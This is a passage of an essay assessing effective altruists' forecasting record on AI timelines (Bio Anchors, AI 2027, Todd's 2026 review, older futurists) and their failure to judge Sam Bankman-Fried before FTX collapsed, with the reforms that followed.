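Cotra's model gave a median date of around 2050, which she brought forward to 2040 in 2022. A post-mortem from February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that most of the model's structure held up. Progress has come from larger data centres and steadily more efficient training, and Cotra was close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall. Her worst error was in algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let a given amount of computing do more. She assumed a rate of about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%.

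Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 times. If AI needs to improve by twelve orders of magnitude from its 2020 level, roughly the distance the post-mortem mentions, that takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7. The correction therefore moves the date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives 2030.

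Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate relied mostly on one paper about image recognition, an easier problem on which researchers had already made most of the readily available gains. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out this weakness at the time, and in 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn listed the assumption among his disagreements and shortened his own forecast. Despite these doubts, the model assigned a probability of less than 10% to a date as early as the one many forecasters later treated as the middle of the range.

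Cotra did better than the superforecasters, though. When analysts put the superforecasters' median forecasts for computing prices, spending and efficiency from the 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, it gave a date of about 2090 for AGI. AGI has not arrived, so the forecast dates can't be graded yet, but for the inputs that can be checked, the actual figures were closer to Cotra's forecasts than to the superforecasters'.

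### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts over shorter periods leave less room for interpretation. On 13 December 2024 Cotra answered a survey of predictions for 2025, with five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one about revenue and one about how much the public would care about AI. Reviewing the results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she noted was the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

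Matthews calls the forecasts of Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the research group Rethink Priorities, "very, very accurate", and cites them in support of his wider trust in the community. He mentions that both underestimated revenue but not that Cotra overestimated benchmark scores. The other people who took the survey also did well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public interest. Many people who choose to fill in such a survey already follow AI closely, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the questions track a worldview in which AI speeds up its own development. The result is good evidence that this group understands the near future of AI, but weaker evidence that Cotra and Wildeford are exceptional forecasters.

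Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the FTX Future Fund and then OpenAI, made bolder claims in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Many readers thought this figure was wild, but it was a fifth to a quarter below the amount Matthews reports. *Situational Awareness* also argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that superintelligence could follow soon after. The accurate investment forecast makes his account of the industry more credible, but it gives much less support to his claims about superintelligence, because companies could have spent the same money and got much weaker systems.

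### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the story could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", but the blog's author, Scott Alexander, was judging a colleague's work, since he helped write the new scenario. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 after a dispute and founded the AI Futures Project, which released *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent before the year ends. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered this plausible, though faster than their median forecasts.

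The AI 2027 scenario also contained many predictions that others could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 their preliminary figure was about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. Most of their qualitative predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants and increasingly useful coding agents, looked about right.

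The team's expectations about the longer future have moved a great deal, in both directions:

- In mid-2025 Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong forecasting record, released a new model that put a superhuman AI programmer in about 2030, two years later than before.
- At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.
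- The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines still and added new methods based on revenue and programmers' productivity.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that all of them now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder.

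The November change followed an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because AI was helping with the work. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive model.

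Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign, because a forecaster who revises the same way every time could have predicted the next revision and should have made it already. But Lifland's date for automated coding moved by well over a year between one quarterly update and the next, so each published median was much less stable than its precision suggested. The team has also changed the milestones it forecasts, which makes its record hard to follow. It has shown most clearly that it reports its misses promptly, including the embarrassing ones.

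### Invented numbers and the look of rigour

The most detailed attack on the scenario's modelling came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In the version that titotal examined, the horizon began at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double. About 40% of the probability went to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

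4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches infinity in less than four years, whatever the starting point. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still become a superhuman programmer by the end of 2029. The 10% figure largely determined the result, but the modellers gave little justification for it and did not vary it in the simulations. titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit the historical data, with arrival dates for superhuman programmers ranging from less than a year away to never.

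The broader complaint was that the charts, code and appendices made guesses look like research, and that people were basing life decisions on them. Lifland checked the article before publication, accepted some of its points and later allowed the 10% figure to vary. The team argues that publishing a flawed model exposes its assumptions to critics like titotal, while a private hunch is much harder to criticise. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't give readers a reason to trust the output. The same caution applies to Cotra's model, in which one weak input moved the answer by a decade or more.

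Later events have not vindicated the model. Its authors' scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and their improved model predicted slower progress than occurred in 2026. But sceptics who took the model's faults as a reason to expect slow progress did worse. Those faults were a reason to doubt the model's date, but not evidence of whether the true date was later or earlier.

### Almost everyone expected too little

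In October 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed 18 months of predictions about AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

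| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours long by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
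| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd, one of the movement's more bullish forecasters, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that last kind by December 2027. Todd also made five formal forecasts in August 2025. Three outcomes fell within the predicted ranges, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than predicted. Todd attributes the errors to a reluctance to believe that the faster trend of 2024 would last. It did last, and the forecasts often fell halfway between it and the older trend. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

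At least one forecast erred in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes a prediction that AI would score 75% on a difficult exam by the end of 2025, but the highest score was 37.2%. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and has long argued that AGI may come soon. But the pattern is consistent with the results of the tournament and Steinhardt's experiment.

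Todd's comparison is good news for effective altruists who were mocked for taking rapid progress seriously, but a little awkward for them because company leaders did best. Critics often dismiss these leaders' predictions as sales talk, but the leaders had seen unreleased models and knew their own spending plans. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics. On short-range questions about AI, inside information and confidence that the trend would continue seem to have mattered more than membership of any movement.

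### Other futurists

Some of the movement's intellectual ancestors forecast badly. The Extropians were an online group of libertarian technologists in the 1990s, and Maxwell Tabarrok's *A double feature on the Extropians* names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson among the prominent members. Tabarrok was struck by how much of today's argument about AI risk they had already covered by 1996. In 1995 seven Extropians, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would consume asteroids, neither of which has happened.

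Dan Luu, a software engineer, wanted to know which methods of long-range prediction work. To avoid picking famous successes, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions whose dates had passed. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil had put his own accuracy at 86%. In 2001 he predicted that within a decade medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining lifespan every year. He based this on an annual gain of almost half a year at the time, but the true figure in the United States was about 0.2 years.

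Holden Karnofsky judged futurists' record more favorably. In 2022 he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science fiction writers who became famous for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files and rated the difficulty of each prediction, from common knowledge to prescient. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones.

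| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also predicted vehicles that hovered a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky argued that if novelists' casual guesses did this well, forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention, because people have put far more work into them.

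Karnofsky had a stake in that conclusion, as he was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and was arguing that this could be humanity's most important century. The grades are also open to dispute. One of his readers objected that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than 50 years, even though the first person orbited the Earth 12 years later. Other graders found that about half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were right, but far fewer of those for 2019. The largest problem is that nobody recorded how often an ordinary well-read person of the time would have been right about the same things, so we can't tell whether a hit rate of 45% is impressive or poor.

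Both reviews fit a rough pattern from *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of past technology predictions. It found that futurists were often right about what would become possible, but expected it too soon and were bad at predicting the social consequences. Effective altruists were also right that powerful AI was possible, but Cotra and Todd expected it too late. Their forecasts of the social consequences, including extinction, mostly remain unresolved.

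A failed warning of catastrophe is a closer comparison for effective altruists' forecasts than a failed prediction about gadgets. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Like effective altruists, he was an educated outsider who reasoned from a growth curve to a catastrophe and urged the world to act. Famines killed millions of people that decade, far fewer than he predicted. World population has since more than doubled, and food per person has risen. Ehrlich was about right on population growth but badly underestimated how much food farmers could grow, although new varieties of wheat were already spreading through India and Pakistan when he wrote. Fear of overpopulation also encouraged harm, including India's forced sterilisations in the mid-1970s. In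 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and he lost on all five.

### Habits that went with accuracy

Luu found that people who predicted well knew their subject in detail and examined their own mistakes closely. Luu drew the good examples, including Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft in the 1990s, from memory, so they may partly reflect selection. Tetlock, however, reached similar conclusions from quite different data.

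Effective altruists are unusually good at acknowledging their forecasting errors. Cotra, Todd and the *AI 2027* team all did so in published reviews, while Kurzweil advertised a success rate many times higher than the one Luu found. The movement's forecasters also give probabilities, which Asimov and Ehrlich rarely did. They still failed to forecast the collapse of FTX, perhaps because people find it easier to assess their predictions about benchmarks than their judgments of friends.

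Their record on the first habit is uneven. Many effective altruists work in AI and know the field well. On pandemics they relied heavily on epidemiologists. The next neglected problem may be in a field where few of them have worked, and the tournament gives no reason to expect them to beat specialists or even a simple trend line there.

Luu found that poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea to everything, most often exponential growth. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, which introduced Luu's review to effective altruists, notes that Luu counts this against effective altruists' own long-range predictions. The evidence from AI only partly supports Luu. Extending measured AI trends by a year or two has worked better than most people's judgement, and Todd's worst errors came from doubting the trend. Kurzweil and Ehrlich went wrong when they extended curves into areas where they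 had not studied what was driving the growth or what might stop it. Predictions of data-centre spending resemble the successful short-range extrapolations. No measured trend covers the step from capable AI to human extinction, so the success of those extrapolations lends little support to predictions of it.

Forecasters can also be accurate by never predicting anything surprising. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved public bets, mostly by waiting for others to make rash claims and betting against them. Luu points out that this method cannot predict a big change until it is already very likely. A donor who followed it in 2015 would have had a perfect record but would have seen no reason to fund work on AI.

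## Cryptocurrency, FTX and the failure to judge an ally

A forecaster as cautious as Caplan would also have ignored Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency is digital money for which a network of computers, instead of a bank, records who owns what. Rationalists heard about Bitcoin very early. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, contacted Wei Dai before almost anyone else, and Hal Finney was the first person other than Nakamoto to make a transaction. Dai and Finney both wrote often on LessWrong. The site's first post about Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents.

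Scott Alexander looked back on this history in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). In 2011, a writer known as Gwern had predicted that a bitcoin might be worth over $10,000, and had quoted a blogger's advice to buy a few, but no more than ten, even if success was very unlikely. If success meant $10,000 a coin, paying 91 cents made sense as long as the chance of success was better than about 1 in 11,000. When Alexander wrote, ten coins were worth $116,000.

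Most readers made little or nothing. In Alexander's survey, 15% of the people who had come to his blog from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from cryptocurrency by December 2017, compared with 9% of all his readers. Only 3% of the LessWrong group had made more than $100,000. Alexander had found the posts convincing and looked up how to buy Bitcoin, but gave up because it seemed like a lot of work. In 2016 he told his father to buy Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. His father's money grew a hundredfold, but Alexander never got round to buying any himself. He gave the community a C and himself an F, and concluded that its members were better at reaching correct beliefs than at acting on them.

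The beliefs were only partly correct. Gwern thought Bitcoin would reach $10,000 if it became the world's currency, but it reached that price without becoming the world's currency. Alexander also took Bitcoin as proof that arguments from enormous payoffs sometimes work, and compared it with the argument that the size of the far future justifies working on AI. But investors who bought anything with a small chance of a thousandfold gain would also have bought into many failed schemes, and it is hard to think of a rule that would have selected only Bitcoin.

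A correct forecast of a coin's price is also weak evidence that the forecaster has judged the people behind it. In *crypto autopsy reply*, Andreev recalled assessing a new coin by asking whether its promised features went beyond Ethereum's, whether anyone disputed the technology and whether the team was credible. Andreev did not try to understand the design in detail, because much worse offerings were making plenty of money. This approach can work during a boom, when buyers profit from bad coins as easily as from good ones, but it is a poor way to find out whether a business is honest because it relies on somebody else having checked.

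Cryptocurrency brought the community a great deal of money. In *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, Alexander thanked Jaan Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and said that big crypto donors had provided much of the support for MIRI, AI safety laboratories and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. He then discussed the industry's Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. One of the movement's own donors, Ben Delo, a co-founder of the exchange BitMEX, had already pleaded guilty in February 2022 to failing to set up the checks against money laundering that American law requires, though President Trump later pardoned him.

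### Returns as evidence

Investment success came up again in 2025, when MacAskill told 80,000 Hours why he now took the early arrival of human-level AI seriously. He contrasted two ways of reasoning. The outside view assumes that broad historical trends will continue and that the present is probably not a special time. The inside view reasons from a mechanism, such as a virus whose cases keep doubling, even when the conclusion breaks the broader trend. MacAskill had informally compared the two since 2017. He thought certain inside-view reasoners in the community had been right about COVID-19, the timing of the vaccines, solar power and AI, and that people had often invested on the basis of such views and earned "far beyond market returns".

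MacAskill did not name an investment, an investor or a sum. Cryptocurrency is not among his four cases, and he did not connect the returns to it. High returns would support the inside view only after counting the losing investments and allowing for the risks taken, since many people who simply held technology shares beat the market in those years. The count would have to include one of the two largest fortunes ever promised to the movement's causes. Most of that fortune was in FTX and its related businesses, and it vanished within days.

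### From earning to give to the Future Fund

MacAskill met Sam Bankman-Fried in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at MIT, and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give his money away, which effective altruists call earning to give. TIME's 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes what followed.

After working at the trading firm Jane Street, Bankman-Fried started his own firm, Alameda Research, in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. They planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists, and so were the first backers. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Tallinn reportedly lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

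The firm split within months. In April 2018 four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive, and threatened to leave if he didn't. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. Bankman-Fried moved to Hong Kong, rebuilt Alameda with a few close allies and, in spring 2019, started FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies.

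FTX grew extremely fast, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. The FTX Future Fund opened the following month under Nick Beckstead. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, roughly four times Todd's estimate of what the whole movement spent on AI in 2019. About $33 million of this went to organisations connected to MacAskill, mainly the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

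MacAskill also endorsed Bankman-Fried personally. In a 2022 interview he called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

### Pandemic money in Washington

Bankman-Fried put much of his political effort into preventing pandemics. His brother Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for $30 billion to prepare for the next one. In 2022 a political action committee that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who ran for Congress in Oregon and made pandemic prevention his main issue. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin. Bankman-Fried publicly gave about $40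 million in that election cycle, mostly to Democrats, and later said he had secretly given about as much to Republicans.

The request to Congress for $30 billion was sensible, but Congress did not provide the money, and voters mostly learned from the Oregon campaign that a crypto billionaire wanted Flynn to win. Prosecutors later alleged that more than $100 million of customers' money had gone into political contributions. Some of the people who lobbied for pandemic preparedness had therefore unknowingly been supported by stolen funds, and the cause suddenly lost its richest advocate.

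### Collapse, conviction and the Anthropic shares

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. A rival exchange said it would sell its FTT, the price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

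A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Neumeister (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Bankman-Fried also had to forfeit $11 billion.

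His attempts to overturn the verdict have failed so far. Kaplan denied him a new trial on 28 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a trial of this kind and whether the forfeiture is constitutional, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

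Bankman-Fried's main defence was that his investments were sound and that customers would get their money back. His best example is Anthropic. In late 2021 he invested $500 million in the then little-known company for a 13.5% stake. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei, who shared his concern about the dangers of powerful AI. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion, to buyers that included Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and a vehicle linked to an Abu Dhabi state investor. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, the same shares were worth about $35 billion at the price range that Anthropic proposed before its stock market listing in November 2026, or 70 times what Bankman-Fried paid.

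The sale helped repay FTX's customers, most of whom were due to receive what their accounts had been worth in dollars in November 2022, plus interest. Those who had held Bitcoin missed its later rise. The courts still rejected the defence. White's *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* quotes the ruling that any rise in the value of Bankman-Fried's purchases was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud". According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026), the judges reasoned that the fraud against customers was complete once their money went to Alameda, even if he meant to return it.

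Bankman-Fried's Anthropic purchase was one of the most profitable early bets on AI that anyone made. He made it for reasons many effective altruists shared, but he used other people's money. If the purchase counts as a success for the movement's view of AI, the fraud belongs in the same record.

### Who knew what before the collapse

At least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME, whose reporters interviewed seven people and read emails and other documents from the time. Mac Aulay and others also warned Beckstead and Karnofsky. By late 2018 senior figures were arguing by email about whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019, and the organisation did not explain why. Semafor's *Effective Altruism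 group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* had reported on the argument soon after FTX collapsed.

Most of the warnings about Bankman-Fried concerned his character. The four executives had written that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Colleagues believed that he had promised to keep 40% of Alameda and then registered himself as its sole owner, and three former employees told TIME that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. These were good reasons to keep him off a charity's board and not to vouch for him to Musk, but weaker reasons to expect an $8 billion theft, because many ruthless founders run solvent companies.

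Other warnings were about money. Naia Bouscal, an engineer at Alameda, recalled that the firm did not know how much money it had or keep a clear record of its trades, and that Bankman-Fried treated its own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool". A firm run that way could easily fail even if everyone in it were honest. The executives also accused him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results.

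Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk was also public. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on Cowen's podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and whether he would keep playing. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that the world survives all ten is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. Someone who reasons this way about the world may reason the same way about a company, and grantees depended on his company surviving.

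None of those who gave the early warnings said that they had foreseen the fraud itself, which prosecutors said began in 2019, after the executives had left. In *some comments on the recent ftx time article*, a former Alameda employee points out that people who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda. TIME does not claim otherwise. Its sources rightly saw a resemblance between the problems of 2018 and those of 2022. American regulators later alleged that there was no meaningful distinction between Alameda's money and that of FTX's customers, which was Bouscal's complaint about the "one pool" on a far larger scale.

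MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions while a law firm was investigating, and Karnofsky did not respond. There are innocent reasons why the leaders might have seen the split as an ordinary quarrel. Some distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier office politics. Michael Lewis recounts in *Going Infinite* (2023) that cryptocurrency worth millions had disappeared, alarming Alameda's managers, but later turned up at another exchange. The firm then prospered, which seemed to prove the doubters wrong.

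But roughly half the staff of a company full of effective altruists had quit, and the people who complained had seen its accounts. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's closeness to MacAskill discouraged others from speaking up, especially if they hoped to work for the movement later. Even without believing every accusation, the leaders could have asked for an independent audit before making much of the movement's plans depend on one man, though his growing wealth gave them more to lose by asking.

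### Cowen's objection

In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, Cowen wrote on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, that almost nobody around the Future Fund had noticed the threat to the fund's own existence, despite being so close to it. He therefore doubted that they could foresee threats to humanity, which are much more complicated and further away. He added that many real dangers result from hubris and human weakness, and that he would rather invest in talented people and good institutions than in more precise predictions of existential risk.

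Adelstein replies that professional investors missed the fraud too. Sequoia Capital, BlackRock and Singapore's state investor Temasek all put money into FTX, and they had more reason than a philosopher to examine its accounts. In early 2022, about 40 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 1% chance that FTX would default on customer funds that year. Members of the movement who had met Bankman-Fried once at a conference had no obvious way to know more than these investors and forecasters did.

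The other reply is that forecasting skill is specific to a domain. Noticing that AI models improve as companies spend more on computing has little in common with noticing that a friend is lying. But this reply also counts against effective altruists, because if skill with AI doesn't carry over to judging a crypto exchange, it may not carry over to other new problems either. Judging people is also part of the work on AI risk, because funders have to decide whom to trust with money and powerful technology.

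Comparing the movement's leaders with professional investors is also too kind to them. MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky had heard from Bankman-Fried's former partners that he lied, and no one has shown that Sequoia had. Sequoia also had less at stake. It wrote off about $214 million, a small part of the money it managed. Effective altruists had let Bankman-Fried become one of their two main prospective funders and their most famous member, so his failure threatened their reputation as well as their budgets.

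An example with invented figures shows how much private warnings matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that effective altruists are unusually good judges of risk. If 90% of good judges and 95% of ordinary ones would have missed a fraud that fooled the market, missing it lowers the observer's estimate only to 49%. But if effective altruists had private warnings, and 60% of good judges and 90% of ordinary ones would have missed the fraud despite those warnings, the estimate falls to 40%.

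The second calculation applies to the few leaders who heard the warnings, and the first applies to nearly everyone else. A researcher who wrote about AI risk in 2014 and never dealt with FTX loses almost no credibility. Cowen is right about the people who ran the fund and promoted its donor, and right that they should have paid more attention to human weakness. His argument is a much weaker reason to reject the movement's views on AI, which others can check without trusting Beckstead or MacAskill.

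### A one-in-three chance

Grantees did not need to suspect fraud to see that the money might disappear. They only needed to ask how often crypto exchanges fail. If an exchange has a 10% chance of failing each year, independent of how it did the year before, its chance of failing within four years is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^4 = 1 − 0.6561 ≈ 34%

FTX lasted about three and a half.

Published figures suggest that 10% was a reasonable guess. In *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (2018), the security researchers Tyler Moore, Nicolas Christin and Janos Szurdi studied 80 exchanges that opened between 2010 and 2015 and found that 38 had since closed. If each exchange had been at risk of closing for four years, this would imply a yearly closure rate of about 15%. Some closures cost customers nothing, but others wiped out their balances.

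FTX was much larger than most of those exchanges, and larger exchanges closed less often. Each doubling of trading volume was associated with 12% lower odds of closure. An exchange with a thousand times the volume, or about ten doublings, would have 72% lower odds, which cuts a 15% yearly rate to about 5%. Even at that rate, the chance of failure within four years is almost one in five. A cautious grantee could reasonably have assumed a four-year risk anywhere from one in five to one in three, far above the 1% a year that Metaculus forecasters gave for a default.

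Few risks could have removed as much of the movement's expected money at once as the collapse of FTX, so someone should have spent an afternoon on the arithmetic before studying most other risks. That is easier to see with hindsight, and charities cannot assign someone to study every possible disaster. But people who argued over whether the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics was 1 in 30 or far lower seldom asked how likely their own funder was to fail.

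Few of them planned as if a third of such donors would fail, either. The Future Fund had promised money it had not yet paid, and when its staff resigned on 10 November 2022, they warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some organisations had already hired people because of those promises. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it reconsidered its budget, then invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding.

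Charities could also lose money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover its recent gifts. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, eventually agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

A one-in-three chance of failure was not a reason to refuse the grants. Charities could have asked for payment up front, kept a larger reserve and avoided long commitments that depended on a single donor. They would also have lost nothing by taking Bankman-Fried's money without presenting him as a model.

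### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In 2024 the charity reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud, but it did not publish the full findings. Rebecca Kagan had resigned from its American board in 2023 over its handling of the affair. She said publicly that she thought leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and then promoted him, and she called for a wider inquiry. Her criticism is compatible with Mintz's main finding, because leaders could have misjudged Bankman-Fried without knowing about the fraud.

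MacAskill and Beckstead left the charity's boards in 2023. That year Effective Ventures announced that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can would become separate organisations, so that a claim against one would no longer endanger the others. Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several colleagues studied possible reforms, including stronger boards, clearer rules on conflicts of interest and better protection for people who report wrongdoing. These reforms address real weaknesses, but most concern how charities run themselves, and none makes anyone responsible for investigating a rich donor.

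Nathan Young, a forecaster active in the movement, raised that gap on LessWrong on 23 November 2026. Young thought the freewheeling regranting of 2022 might be returning. In regranting, a fund gives individuals a budget and lets each choose whom to support. The Future Fund did this on a large scale and kept the regrantors' names private. The first answer in Young (2026), *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, was that nobody had paid for investigations of billionaires. Young argued that Coefficient Giving should have set money aside to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own main funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, however awkward.

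Austin Chen, who works on regranting at Manifund, thought the worst errors in 2022 were things people failed to do. Chen respected the reason for keeping regrantors' names private, which was to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but doubted that it had worked. Manifund publishes its regrantors' names. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for people who might fund them, and of a regrantor who favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and may be wrong, and secrecy makes them hard to check, which is a good argument for publishing the names.

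Young and Chen also discussed a better way to report misconduct. Chen proposed a kind of court for the AI safety community that would hear disputes and publish its reasoning. Young worried that any such system might discourage people from speaking freely. Young invited investigative journalists to apply for money from Lightcone Commons, a new funding programme, and suggested prediction markets on whether the programme's evaluators would fail to declare an important conflict of interest.

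The Metaculus forecast shows that public betting would have done little about FTX, because the people with the most useful information had reasons to keep quiet. Paid investigators might have persuaded some of them to talk. But Young asked whether the community would listen if investigators told it "hard things", and in 2018 people who had worked in the same office as Bankman-Fried volunteered such warnings. An investigator's report would need to go to someone with the authority to turn down a donor's money, and turning money down is harder now that so much of the movement's expected funding depends on the shares of a few AI companies.

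## Whether acting early on AI reduced the danger or added to it

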